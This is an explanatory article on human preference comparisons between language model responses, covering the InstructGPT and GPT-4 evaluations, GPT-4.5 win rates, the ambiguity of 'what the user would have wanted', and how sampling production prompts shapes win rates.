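# Human preference comparisons of language model responses on real user prompts

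## The comparison and its best-known example

A human preference comparison is a test of a language model, the kind of program that writes ChatGPT's replies. People read the model's answer and another model's answer to the same request and say which they prefer. Developers run these tests because much of what people ask chatbots for has no answer key. People have to read the responses to a request like "make this email sound less angry" because there is no marking scheme a computer could apply, as there is for an arithmetic problem.

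Suppose a user pastes in a long email to her landlord about a broken boiler and types "make this shorter". The prompt is all of that text, including the email. It is a production prompt because she sent it through a product she was really using, not as a test. The developer later gives the prompt to two models, and each writes one response. The first cuts the email to four sentences and keeps the date by which she wants the boiler working. The second offers five tips for writing concisely. In one pairwise comparison, a labeller reads the prompt and both responses and picks the shortened email. Labellers are people the developer pays to judge responses, and they have normally had no contact with the user.

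The developer does the same with, say, 1,000 prompts. If the labellers pick the new model's response on 620 of them, its win rate is 62% against the other model, which is called the baseline. Some labellers will want to call a draw, so the developer needs a rule for counting draws. Two equally good models would each score about 50%, so 62% is twelve points above an even split. It does not mean that the model got 38% of its responses wrong. The same model would also have a different win rate against a different baseline.

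### Training with preferences and testing with them

Developers use these judgements for both training and evaluation, and the two uses are easy to confuse because one paper often describes both. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, did both in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started from GPT-3, a model trained to predict the next word of a web page, and wanted it to do what its user asked. They called the resulting models InstructGPT.

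For training, they showed labellers between four and nine responses to one prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The researchers then fitted a reward model to these comparisons. A reward model reads a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, r. Its training adjusts r until the gap between two responses matches the odds that a labeller would choose one over the other:

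P(labeller picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the chance for the higher-scoring response to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards the kind that score well, without a labeller reading them. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward model is a rough substitute for the labellers. In one experiment, such models correctly predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from 72.4% of the time.

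Evaluation takes place after training and does not change the model. The researchers took prompts from customers whose prompts had not been used in training, collected responses from the finished model and a baseline, and had labellers compare them. Labellers had put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but the researchers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A labeller who followed the instructions both times could therefore rank the same two responses to a dangerous request one way for training and the other way for evaluation.

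According to Ouyang and colleagues, researchers first tried training on human preferences with simulated robots and Atari games, then moved on to tasks such as summarising text. In 2022, Ouyang's team applied the method to a wider range of prompts, including almost anything that OpenAI's customers typed. Because a prompt's intention can be unclear, the team wanted a person to judge it and made labeller preference their main metric. The public test sets of the time would have been a poor substitute. Classification and question answering, which are easy to mark automatically, made up only about 18% of what customers used the models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

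Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 on 85 ± 3% of comparisons, and on 71 ± 4% when GPT-3 was given a few worked examples. Both models had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size. The labellers even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-size GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger. The same training lowered scores on some of the public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, though a change to the method recovered much of the loss. A developer who looked only at those tests could have concluded that RLHF made the model worse.

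The customers' prompts came from the Playground, a web page where they could try the models by hand. The researchers excluded data from customers who were using the models in production.

### GPT-4 against GPT-3.5

The best-known comparison on production prompts appears in just one sentence and one footnote of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI collected prompts that users had sent through ChatGPT and through its API, which lets other software call its models. It removed prompts with disallowed or sensitive content, including personal data, as well as short prompts ("Hello, ChatGPT!") and overly common ones. The dataset had 5,214 prompts.

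GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 each generated one response per prompt. OpenAI sent human labellers each prompt with the two responses in random order, without telling them which model had written which. Going by the prompt, they had to decide whether a response was "what the user would have wanted". The labellers preferred GPT-4's response on 70.2% of the prompts.

That means GPT-4 won on about 3,660 prompts. The other 1,554 or so were wins for GPT-3.5, or draws if the labellers were allowed to record them.

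The design limits some obvious sources of bias. Because each model gave a single response, OpenAI could not pick the best of several attempts for the model it was about to launch. The responses did not show which model wrote them, so a labeller who expected the newer model to be better could not rely on its name. A habit of choosing whichever response came first would have helped both models about equally.

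OpenAI cites the figure as evidence that GPT-4 is much better than earlier models at following user intent. Most of the results reported alongside it come from exams and academic benchmarks, which give a different picture of the two models. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored among the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 among the bottom 10%. Yet the labellers did not prefer GPT-4 on three in ten ordinary prompts. Perhaps many of those prompts were easy enough for both models to answer well, but OpenAI gives no breakdown that would settle it. It does report that GPT-4 did as well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before RLHF as after it. Those scores therefore barely reflect the stage of training meant to make a model do what its user wants, which is a good reason to have a preference comparison as well.

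The instruction does not match the result. Whether a response is what the user would have wanted (an ambiguous phrase) is naturally a yes-or-no question about one response, but the result is a preference between two. The random order suggests that the labellers saw both responses and chose the one that came closer, but OpenAI does not describe how they got from the question to a preference.

This matters whenever the yes-or-no answer is the same for both models. If both had shortened the email to the landlord competently, the labeller would have had to choose on some other ground, such as tone. If both had offered writing tips instead, the labeller would have picked the list they preferred, and the developer would have counted a full win. A win rate of 70.2% is therefore compatible with GPT-4 giving what they wanted to nearly every user or to rather few. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers also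 marked each response from 1 to 7 for overall quality and recorded whether it had failed to follow the instruction, which helps to tell such cases apart. The main text of the GPT-4 report has no such marks for the 5,214 prompts.

Several other things are missing from the main text:

- the number of labellers, and anything about who they were
- how many of them judged each prompt
- whether they could declare a tie, and how OpenAI counted it if so
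- a confidence interval
- the full instructions, of which there is only a one-sentence paraphrase
- the share of prompts that the filters removed
- the split between ChatGPT and API prompts
- which GPT-3.5 was the baseline (a factuality test in the same document uses three versions of ChatGPT based on it)

The missing interval is a minor gap, because a reader can work out a rough one from the number of prompts, and it is narrow. The filters are a more serious gap, because nobody outside OpenAI can work out what they did. The result describes most of what users sent if the filters removed one prompt in twenty, but only a selected part if they removed half. The missing rule for ties is nearly as serious, since 70.2% means something different if no ties were allowed than if a tenth of the prompts were tied.

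OpenAI says at the start that it is withholding details of the model's architecture, hardware, data and training for competitive and safety reasons. Neither reason seems to apply much to the number of labellers. A year earlier, Ouyang and colleagues, also at OpenAI, reported hiring about 40 labellers and gave intervals for their win rates.

### GPT-4.5 and reporting practice in 2025

OpenAI was still publishing preference win rates two years later, in *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), the launch page for what was then its largest model. The page gives GPT-4.5 win rates of 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% against the earlier GPT-4o. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's largest model GPT-4.5 is now available for ChatGPT Plus* (2025), these figures are for creative intelligence, professional questions and everyday questions, in that order. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (2025), published on launch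 day, gives the same range from OpenAI's chart.

The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm*, which draws on an interview with OpenAI's Mark Chen, gives higher figures of 60% for everyday use and nearly 70% for productivity and knowledge work. Chen may have been rounding generously or referring to another round of testing. The launch page is the better source because OpenAI published it and its figures are more precise.

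The text around the GPT-4.5 chart gives less detail about method than the 2023 footnote. OpenAI defines the measure as the percentage of queries on which testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o. It does not specify there whether real users wrote the queries, how many testers took part or whether they knew which model was which, so we can't assume that it used the GPT-4 protocol again.

The blogger Zvi, in *On GPT-4.5*, thought the win rates "not actually that high" and wanted to see them again with an "about the same" button, or without the questions that GPT-4o already answers about as well as anyone could. Some arithmetic supports him. GPT-4.5 would win 57% of comparisons if testers saw no difference on 86% of the queries and chose at random, but preferred GPT-4.5 on all of the remaining 14%. It would also win 57% if it were very slightly better at everything. The difference matters to a user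 deciding whether to pay more for the new model, but forced choices between two responses don't show which is the case.

Nathan Labenz, whom Zvi quotes, was more impressed. He pointed out that the original GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 only 70 to 30, and that a 63% win rate is worth almost 100 points in Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess. (The usual formula gives 94 points for 63.2% and 149 for 70.2%.) But the two win rates are not directly comparable, because GPT-4o was a much stronger opponent than GPT-3.5 and the prompts may have been of a different kind.

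A small public test seemed to favor GPT-4o over GPT-4.5. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, posted pairs of responses to five prompts and let people vote, and Willison noted that GPT-4o won four of the five rounds. With so few rounds, GPT-4o would still win four or more about one time in nine even if GPT-4.5 had a 56.8% chance of winning each. The poll therefore neither refutes nor supports OpenAI's figure for creative queries.

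The public also votes on a much larger scale on Chatbot Arena, where visitors type their own prompts, see two anonymous responses and vote for one. The person who wrote the prompt is therefore also the judge. Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena* reported a strong debut there for the new model. By then, Karpathy had lost some of his confidence in the site. In remarks that Zvi reproduces, he complained that developers had begun to overfit to it, partly by mining prompts and partly by using its rankings as a training signal. When a developer trains on the same votes that are used to evaluate its model, a high ranking becomes weaker evidence that the model is any good for other people.

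By this time, preference was one of several measures. OpenAI's (2025) system card for GPT-4.5, the safety testing document released with the model, describes a test on conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI selected the most toxic conversations and used an automatic grader to check each new response against its policy. GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe output on 98% of them and GPT-4o on 94.5%. These prompts also came from real users, but the grader passed or failed each response on its own, and no person stated a preference.

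The launch page also has an appendix of academic benchmarks, where OpenAI cautions that such tests do not always reflect real-world usefulness. The caution is fair, but it is also convenient for OpenAI, because GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems, far behind the 87.3% of o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. OpenAI published a preference rate for GPT-4.5 against GPT-4o but not against o3-mini.

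By August 2025, OpenAI was also using preference rates to train ChatGPT's router, a component introduced with GPT-5 that decides which of several models should answer a given prompt. According to *GPT-5 登場* (2025), the Chinese version of the launch page, OpenAI continually trains the router on signals from real use: when users switch models, how often they prefer particular responses, and how correct the answers prove to be.

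## What "what the user would have wanted" can mean

OpenAI's question to the GPT-4 labellers, whether a response was what the user would have wanted, has at least five reasonable readings:

- the literal reading: which response does what the words of the prompt ask for?
- the intent reading: which does what the prompt author meant to ask for?
- the choice reading: which would she pick if she saw both?
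- the informed-choice reading: which would she pick after checking both, with all the relevant facts?
- the interests reading: which is better for her, whatever she would pick?

On many prompts the reading makes no difference. If someone asks for the capital of France, "Paris" beats "Lyon" on all five.

### One email, five readings

Suppose the tenant with the broken boiler gets no reply from her landlord. A week later she pastes her email into the chatbot again and types "make this stronger". One model writes a forceful email that she could send as it stands. It ends with the claim that she can legally stop paying rent until the boiler works. That is false where she lives, and landlords there can evict tenants who don't pay. The other model writes a measured email that gives the landlord a deadline. It leaves a gap for the date she first reported the fault and notes above the email that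 her draft didn't include it.

| Reading | Winner | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | Forceful | She asked for a stronger email, and this one has the stronger wording |
| Intent | Probably measured | She wants an email the landlord can't brush off, and did not mean to ask for a false claim |
| Choice | Probably forceful | She is angry, doesn't know the law and could send it at once |
| Informed choice | Probably measured | She now knows that the claim is false and that acting on it could cost her the flat |
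| Interests | Probably measured | She needs heating and a secure home more than she needs to sound angry |

Most of these verdicts could change. The tenant may have wanted to sound furious, in which case the forceful email wins on intent too. But few people who ask for a stronger email want an invented legal right in it. Ouyang and colleagues had their labellers count truthfulness among the user's implicit intentions. On that view, an email with the false claim fails to do what she meant, even though she never mentioned accuracy.

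Full information also doesn't guarantee that she picks the measured email. She might learn that the claim is false, guess that her landlord doesn't know that, and send the forceful email as a bluff. Whether the bluff would be in her interests depends on how the landlord reacts. If it frightened him into fixing the boiler the next day, the forceful email would have served her better.

The choice of reading can decide which model wins. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts resemble this one, and the new model always writes the forceful response to them. If the models split the other 900 evenly, the new model's win rate is 55% when labellers choose what users would pick on sight, and 45% when they choose what users would pick after checking. Detailed instructions could specify which reading to use, but the one sentence OpenAI published does not.

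### What stays the same in "would have wanted"

To judge what the tenant would have wanted, the labeller has to imagine something that did not happen, since she never saw these two responses. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), writing about software agents, describes the usual way to answer such a question as changing one or more facts, leaving the others alone, and working out what follows. Here the labeller imagines the tenant seeing two new emails, but doesn't change her ignorance of housing law, her bad mood, her purpose or the ten minutes she has before work.

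That is the choice reading. The informed-choice reading also changes what she knows and how much time she has, and it is hard to change only those two things. A tenant who has just learned that she could lose her flat may calm down, or give up on the email and ring a housing adviser. The interests reading depends on a forecast of what would happen after she sent each email, not on her choice.

The phrase also leaves open when she would have wanted it. She might prefer the forceful email at eleven at night and the measured one the next morning. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on how people's stated preferences about an experience can vary with when they are asked.

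*Causal Analysis* relies on knowledge of similar agents to answer a "what if" question about an agent that it can't simply run again. It concludes that without a suitable comparison group, there is no hope of a meaningful answer. A labeller is in much the same position. The comparison group is everyone who might send that email with those three words, and these people want very different things.

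Doctors and families face a similar problem when a patient can't speak for herself. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) describes the two traditional standards. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate tries to make the decision the patient would have made. If nobody knows her preferences, the best-interest standard applies, and the surrogate tries to do what is best for her. OpenAI's wording resembles substituted judgment. But surrogates often get patients' wishes wrong even though many are close relatives, and the labeller has never met the tenant.

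If labellers followed the medical rule, they would fall back on the tenant's interests whenever they couldn't tell what she wanted. OpenAI does not disclose whether its labellers did this. Ouyang and colleagues told theirs to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, which spares labellers from guessing but probably also removes some of the prompts on which the readings differ most.

### Why the prompt often leaves the answer open

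*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) treats a prompt as a partial specification of what the user intends. In its model, the labeller reads the prompt, infers an intent without stating it, and then chooses between two responses. The odds of choosing each response follow the same formula as in a reward model, except that each response's score depends on the intent behind the prompt. Since one prompt can fit several intents, a response's expected benefit to the user is its average benefit across those intents, weighted by how probable each is.

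Invented numbers for the tenant's email can illustrate this. Suppose 60% of the people who would send her prompt want to sound angrier, and for them the forceful email is two points better. The other 40% want an email that the landlord can't dispute, and for them it is six points worse. On average the forceful email is worse by 1.2 points (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6). Yet if labellers guess the two intents in those proportions and then choose according to the formula, they pick the forceful email 53% of the time, because each vote counts the same whether the user has a little or a lot to lose.

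Pitis and colleagues also divide a judge's possible error into misjudging how well the responses serve a known intent and guessing the wrong intent. Their analysis is about reward models, but it applies equally well to people. A housing lawyer could say exactly how good each email is for a given purpose and still be wrong about the tenant's purpose.

The economist Amartya Sen called a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to hold under all conceivable circumstances. Many preference judgements, perhaps most, are non-basic, meaning that some further fact would reverse them. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking.

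Real prompts are often this incomplete. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to sort 3,580 queries from five test sets, including 2,500 from Chatbot Arena, into overlapping categories. About 76% were open-ended, meaning that many different detailed answers could be valid. About 19% depended on opinions or personal values, and 18% lacked information essential to answering.

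Malaviya's team then had language models invent the missing context as follow-up questions and answers. For the question "Is coffee good for you?", the context might be that the user has high blood pressure. Without any context, human judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%, with ties in the other 11%.

When only the human judges saw the context, the result barely changed, and GPT-4o still trailed by 41% to 51%. Showing the context only to AI judges, by contrast, reversed their verdict. Humans favoured GPT-4o, by 53% to 33%, only when the models had also seen the context before answering. In a comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, showing the context only to the human judges cut Claude's lead from 21 points to 9, mostly because ties became more common. Each figure is based on at most 100 queries, so small shifts mean little and even the reversal needs to be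 replicated.

The invented context suggests that a comparison without context partly measures which model's generic answer people prefer. That model may not be the one that would do best with more information about the user. The invented context can't show what the real users who wrote those queries wanted.

### Gabriel's six goals

The five readings roughly follow distinctions in Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), which lists six things an AI system could align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values.

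A system that follows instructions literally can give people what they asked for but didn't want, as when King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. A system that follows intentions avoids this problem, but it must understand language, culture and institutions to work out what people mean. People's intentions can also be misinformed or harmful.

Revealed preferences are the preferences a person's behaviour shows. The choice reading is closest to this, though the labeller has to predict the tenant's choice because nobody has observed it. Gabriel objects that many different sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour, and that people choose things that harm them, for example through ignorance or addiction. Following Sen, he adds that people adapt their preferences to their circumstances. A tenant who has only ever had bad landlords may prefer an email that apologises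 for bothering the landlord, and the choice reading would then rank that email higher.

The tenant's informed preferences are what she would want if she were rational and had the facts. Using them removes many mistakes, but someone has to correct the preferences she actually shows, so the method no longer relies on observation alone. Informed preferences can also include bad aims. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that reason and full information are compatible with any end, so the well-informed tenant can still bluff.

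Interests include goods such as health, shelter, education and autonomy. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about these than about which aims are rational. But something can be in my interest without my being entitled to it, as when I would benefit from stealing. He therefore turns last to values, where the system does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it.

None of the five readings matches values, because OpenAI's phrase refers only to the user. The landlord has a fair complaint about being threatened with a law that doesn't exist, even if the threat works. His complaint could count for more in Ouyang and colleagues' final evaluations, which put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

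### The dispute over preferences

Tan and colleagues argue that developers should not treat preferences as the target of alignment. Their main objection is that a preference contains very little information, because it ranks one option above another without giving the reason. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against each other where she can, and then decides. A vote records only the decision. If the tenant votes for the forceful email, the developer can't tell whether she liked the anger, the polish or the legal threat.

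A person may weigh two options and be unable to rank them, yet not find them equally good. A labeller who has to pick one then records a preference they do not have. A "tie" button does not quite capture their view either, because it implies that the options are equally good.

Preferences also change, and the response may change them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct preferences through interaction, so a test of satisfaction can't distinguish a system that respects users from one that shapes what they want. The tenant may never have considered withholding rent until she read the forceful email. If she then prefers that email, it satisfies a preference it helped create.

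Tan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead follow the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits what it doesn't know about the person, leaves hard choices to her, respects her values and considers other people. The measured email does better by that standard. Tan and colleagues add that paid labellers already judge this way. When labellers assess how well a response follows instructions, they are judging whether it is a good response of its kind, not whether they would like it as end users.

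This seems a fair description of what a labeller does with a stranger's email. On this account, the 70.2% result shows that GPT-4 more often met the labellers' idea of a good response, which makes it weaker evidence for OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 follows user intent better.

The best defence of preferences is that they leave the decision with the user. The tenant knows her landlord and how she wants to sound, and a labeller who picks the measured email for her own good may be overruling her based on a guess. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) warns that a system built on a poor model of someone's reflective preferences could undermine the autonomy it was meant to protect.

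Choices are also observable, as Gabriel acknowledges. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses a formal model in which human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences, though it does not endorse that as a full account of alignment. There is no comparable record of a person's interests or of the ideal assistant, so somebody has to decide what they are.

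The reply is convincing about tone but much less so about the false claim. Letting the tenant rely on an error she would want to know about is a poor way to respect her judgement. When paid labellers judge the responses, neither advantage fully applies, because the tenant makes no choice and the developer observes only what the labeller chose. The argument works better for public voting sites, where people judge responses to their own prompts.

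Tan and colleagues do accept learning from preferences in narrow settings, such as travel planning or homework, where people can usually weigh one consideration against another. Rewriting one email is probably such a setting. Their objection is stronger when a developer treats thousands of these votes as a measure of how well a model serves people in general. The debate continues, and Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reports growing doubt among philosophers that aligning a machine with preferences also aligns it with values.

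### Customers and end users

So far, the same person has written the prompt and read the response, but this isn't always the case when a business builds a product on a developer's API. Suppose a property company runs a chat assistant for its tenants. The company writes a standing instruction to keep all messages polite and avoid legal threats, and its software adds whatever the tenant types, so the model receives one prompt with two authors. If the tenant wants a stronger email than the company's instruction allows, "the user" in OpenAI's question could mean either of them.

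Ouyang and colleagues raise this conflict in a section called "Who are we aligning to?". Their training prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the models learned from what customers found valuable and only in some cases from what the customers' own users found valuable. A customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. The labellers could not see where a prompt came from or who would read the response.

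The conflict was probably rarer in these prompts, which customers typed by hand into the Playground, than it would be in traffic from finished products. But labellers still lacked context. The researchers at first asked them whether each output was potentially harmful, then dropped the question because it took too much speculation about how people would use the outputs. Labellers have to speculate in much the same way when they guess whose wishes should count.

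Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that labellers, researchers or customers are the right source of preferences. One workable rule would be to let the company set limits and, within them, prefer the response the tenant would have wanted. Labellers could apply this rule only if the developer showed them which words came from the company and which from the tenant.

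## Drawing prompts from real traffic

A large chatbot receives far more prompts than anyone could judge. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT received 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, while the GPT-4 comparison used 5,214 prompts. A developer therefore has to decide whose prompts to use, how many to take from each person and which to discard. Each decision can change the win rate even if the models stay the same. OpenAI published no dates, cap per user or weights for its GPT-4 prompts, but Ouyang and colleagues documented many of their sampling decisions for InstructGPT.

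### Product, period and permission

Most of the InstructGPT prompts came from Playground customers using an early version of the model, which OpenAI released as a beta in early 2021. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist it had started with its own employees, so the group was skewed towards people those employees knew.

Ouyang and colleagues chose the Playground over production traffic because informed consent was easier to get there. Whenever a user switched to an InstructGPT model, an alert told them that OpenAI could use their prompts to train future models. OpenAI doesn't show such an alert to people who use a customer's finished app, so the need for consent kept finished products out of the sample. As the researchers describe it, the alert was about training, so a user who read it might not have guessed that a contractor would read their prompt.

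In a survey experiment reported in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), respondents found uses of chatbot data significantly less appropriate when nobody had told the user about the collection. Of the same respondents, 47% had asked ChatGPT for health advice and 35% had discussed their finances with it. If people with prompts like these opt out more often than others, a sample that respects their choice will contain fewer such prompts than the real traffic. Respecting that choice is worth the loss of coverage, but the developer should disclose the loss.

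Chatterji and colleagues sampled ChatGPT messages only from consumer plans, which left out business, enterprise and education accounts. They also excluded users who had opted out of training, gave their age as under 18 or weren't logged in, as well as banned or deactivated accounts and conversations that users had deleted. They classed 27% of messages in June 2025 as work, but that figure leaves out the accounts that employers pay for. A win rate computed on the same sample would also omit those accounts.

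The period that prompts are drawn from matters because the way people use chatbots changes quickly. Writing fell from 36% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later, while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. A model that wins 70% of writing prompts and 50% of everything else would have a win rate of 57.2% on the 2024 traffic and 54.8% on the 2025 traffic.

### Messages, conversations and users

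Suppose the tenant asks for a shorter email, then a stronger one, then ten small changes, for a total of twelve messages in one conversation. If the developer draws messages at random, she is twelve times as likely to appear as someone who asked a single question. If it draws conversations at random, the two are equally likely to appear.

Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations, took one message from each, and weighted the results to match the total number of messages sent each day. For other research questions, they sampled at most six messages per user. They classified each message together with the ten before it, because many messages make no sense alone, such as "10 more" after a request for three cultural activities to do with teenagers. A labeller would also need the earlier turns, which include an older model's replies.

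Some people use chatbots much more than others. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected full ChatGPT histories from 1,252 paid participants in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for *How People Use ChatGPT*, which shares its main title with a separate study. The median participant had 60 conversations, but the mean was 162 because a minority had many more.

Heavy users also want different things from light users. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that those who were active on more days brought more complex and more professional tasks. This difference appeared early, so practice was not the main reason for it. A model could easily suit one group better than the other.

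Suppose ten heavy users send 90 prompts each and 100 light users send one each. Labellers prefer model A on 70% of the heavy users' prompts and 40% of the light users' prompts.

| Counting rule | Votes from heavy users | Votes from light users | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt counts once | 900 | 100 | 67% |
| At most ten prompts per user | 100 | 100 | 55% |
| Every user counts once | 10 | 100 | 42.7% |

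Suppose ten users submit 90 prompts each and prefer model A's response on 70% of them, while 100 other users submit one prompt each and 40% of them prefer A's. A wins 67% of the comparisons if every prompt counts, and 55% if each user is capped at ten prompts. If each user's win rate is averaged with equal weight, A wins only about 43% and loses to its rival. A cap of five prompts per user produces a tie, so a developer who sets the cap after seeing the votes can determine which model wins.

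The right rule depends on the question. Counting every prompt estimates the share of all requests that A handles better, which is what a company needs if it wants to improve the bulk of its traffic. Counting every user once estimates how the average person fares. A cap answers neither question exactly, though it does stop one customer with an odd habit from dominating the result. I would rather see the 70% and the 40% reported separately than any of the three totals. (The 70% is also shakier than 900 prompts suggest, as only ten people wrote them.)

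Ouyang and colleagues capped prompts at 200 per user ID, though their appendix gives the cap as roughly 200 per organisation. The two rules differ if an organisation has many users. In the example above, a cap of 200 would change nothing. But their test set held 3,196 prompts from about 1,770 customers, an average of 1.81 each. Unless a few customers supplied a large share of the prompts, the InstructGPT win rates are closer to an average over customers than an average over prompts.

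The training and test data were split by customer ID. One customer's prompts tend to resemble each other, so a random split would have put near-copies of training prompts into the test set.

### Duplicates, greetings and long documents

Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicates by looking for prompts that shared a long opening. This catches prompts from a customer who sends the same instruction every day with a new product description at the end. It misses prompts that start differently but end the same way, such as a new email each day followed by "make this shorter". The rule would also work badly on prompts from finished products. Every prompt from the property company's assistant begins with the company's standing instruction, so the filter could discard nearly all the tenants' questions as duplicates.

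Repetition can make up most of a log. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes cleaning the largest release of the public WildChat collection. Removing exact copies cut it from 3.20 million conversations to 2.87 million. Later, a filter for frequently repeated seven-word sequences cut the remaining English conversations from 1,016,665 to 247,830. Hicke and Tomlinson traced huge spikes in the same collection to prompts built from identical templates for tasks like translation. These prompts look more like software calling a model than people chatting.

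Whether to remove those copies depends on what the win rate is meant to describe. If it is meant to describe the volume of use, 500 translations through one template should all count, because each is a use of the model. If it is meant to describe the variety of tasks, one is enough. A developer who wants to reflect volume without paying for 500 near-identical judgements can have labellers judge a handful and give those more weight.

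OpenAI removed short and very common prompts from the GPT-4 comparison, which has a similar effect. Two polite replies to "Hello, ChatGPT!" barely differ, so a vote between them is mostly noise. But greetings are part of the traffic, and removing prompts on which the models are evenly matched moves the win rate away from 50%. If the removed prompts made up a tenth of the traffic and their votes would have split evenly, GPT-4's win rate over all traffic would be 68.2% instead of 70.2%. If they made up a third, it would be 63.5%.

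At the other end, Ouyang and colleagues dropped prompts of more than 1,000 tokens (word fragments), or about 750 English words. Their models could handle only about 2,000 tokens of prompt and response together. (The 1,000-token limit may not have applied to the test set, since their table of lengths includes a test prompt of 1,836 tokens.) The cutoff can't have affected many prompts, as the median test prompt had 49 tokens. But length limits affect some tasks more than others. Summarisation prompts averaged 424 tokens, against 89 for open questions, because people who want a summary paste in the document.

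Language filters also remove some kinds of conversation more than others. About 96% of the InstructGPT prompts were in English. Among the Indian participants in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, 89% of conversations that asked the model to carry out a task were in English, compared with only 69% of those in which people mainly expressed feelings or reflections. An English-only test would leave out about 11% of the task conversations and 31% of the expressive ones.

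Labellers also filter out some prompts. The InstructGPT labellers skipped very unclear tasks and generally skipped prompts that required expertise they lacked. A developer can show how much this matters by publishing the number of prompts skipped.

### The mix of tasks

Ouyang and colleagues had labellers sort the prompts used for the reward model by task:

- generation, such as writing a story or an advert: 45.6%
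- open question answering: 12.4%
- brainstorming: 11.2%
- chat: 8.4%
- rewriting: 6.6%
- summarisation: 4.2%
- classification: 3.5%
- questions about a supplied text: 2.6%
- extracting information from a text: 1.9%
- other: 3.5%

ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 was very different. Chatterji and colleagues classified about 29% of messages as practical guidance (tutoring, how-to advice and creative ideas), 24% as writing and 24% as seeking information. The two sets of categories differ, so they can't be compared exactly, but people had clearly moved from asking for text towards asking for information and advice. Even within writing, about two-thirds of messages asked ChatGPT to change text the user supplied. The tenant's email would have been a more typical prompt in 2025 than in 2021.

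The newer histories, which run to February 2026, show a similar mix of topics. However, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that conversations in which people express themselves had grown to roughly a fifth of the total in each country. Chatterji and colleagues had put such messages at 11%, under a somewhat different definition. Part of the rise is real, because the share rose by 13.7 points among the same users between their first three active months and their last three. The participants did paid online micro-work, so the level may differ among other users.

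This changes the labeller's job, because she can judge a short story by reading it, but to judge advice about a new medicine she has to know whether it is true. A model that writes charming stories and gives mediocre advice would have done better on the 2021 mix than on the 2025 one.

A developer can correct for the mix by stratifying, which means dividing the traffic into groups, drawing a chosen number of prompts from each, and weighting the results by the groups' real shares. Stratifying also lets the developer draw enough prompts from small groups. Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 42 programming prompts, too few for a precise win rate. Suppose the developer instead draws 300 programming prompts and 700 others, and the new model wins on 80% of the programming prompts and 50% of the others. The unweighted win rate is 59%, but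 it counts programming at about seven times its real share. With the right weights, the win rate is 51.3% (0.042 × 80% + 0.958 × 50%).

Hicke and Tomlinson stratified users by activity, drawing about 250 users for each number of active days from one to 49, and another group of users with 50 or more. That gave them enough heavy users to study. They used a separate random sample of conversations to describe Copilot's traffic as a whole.

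### Prompts written for the old model

People adapt their prompts to the model they are using. Someone who wanted baby names from GPT-3 might type "Baby name ideas for a boy: 1. Alfred 2. Theo 3." and let the model continue the list. With InstructGPT, they could ask for a list. A comparison on logged prompts therefore favours the model they were written for.

Ouyang and colleagues expected prompts sent to InstructGPT to put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results did not change significantly, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. This is good evidence that InstructGPT's lead was not only due to how people had phrased their requests. Developers replacing a model can easily repeat this check, since they usually have logs from both the old model and a trial of the new one.

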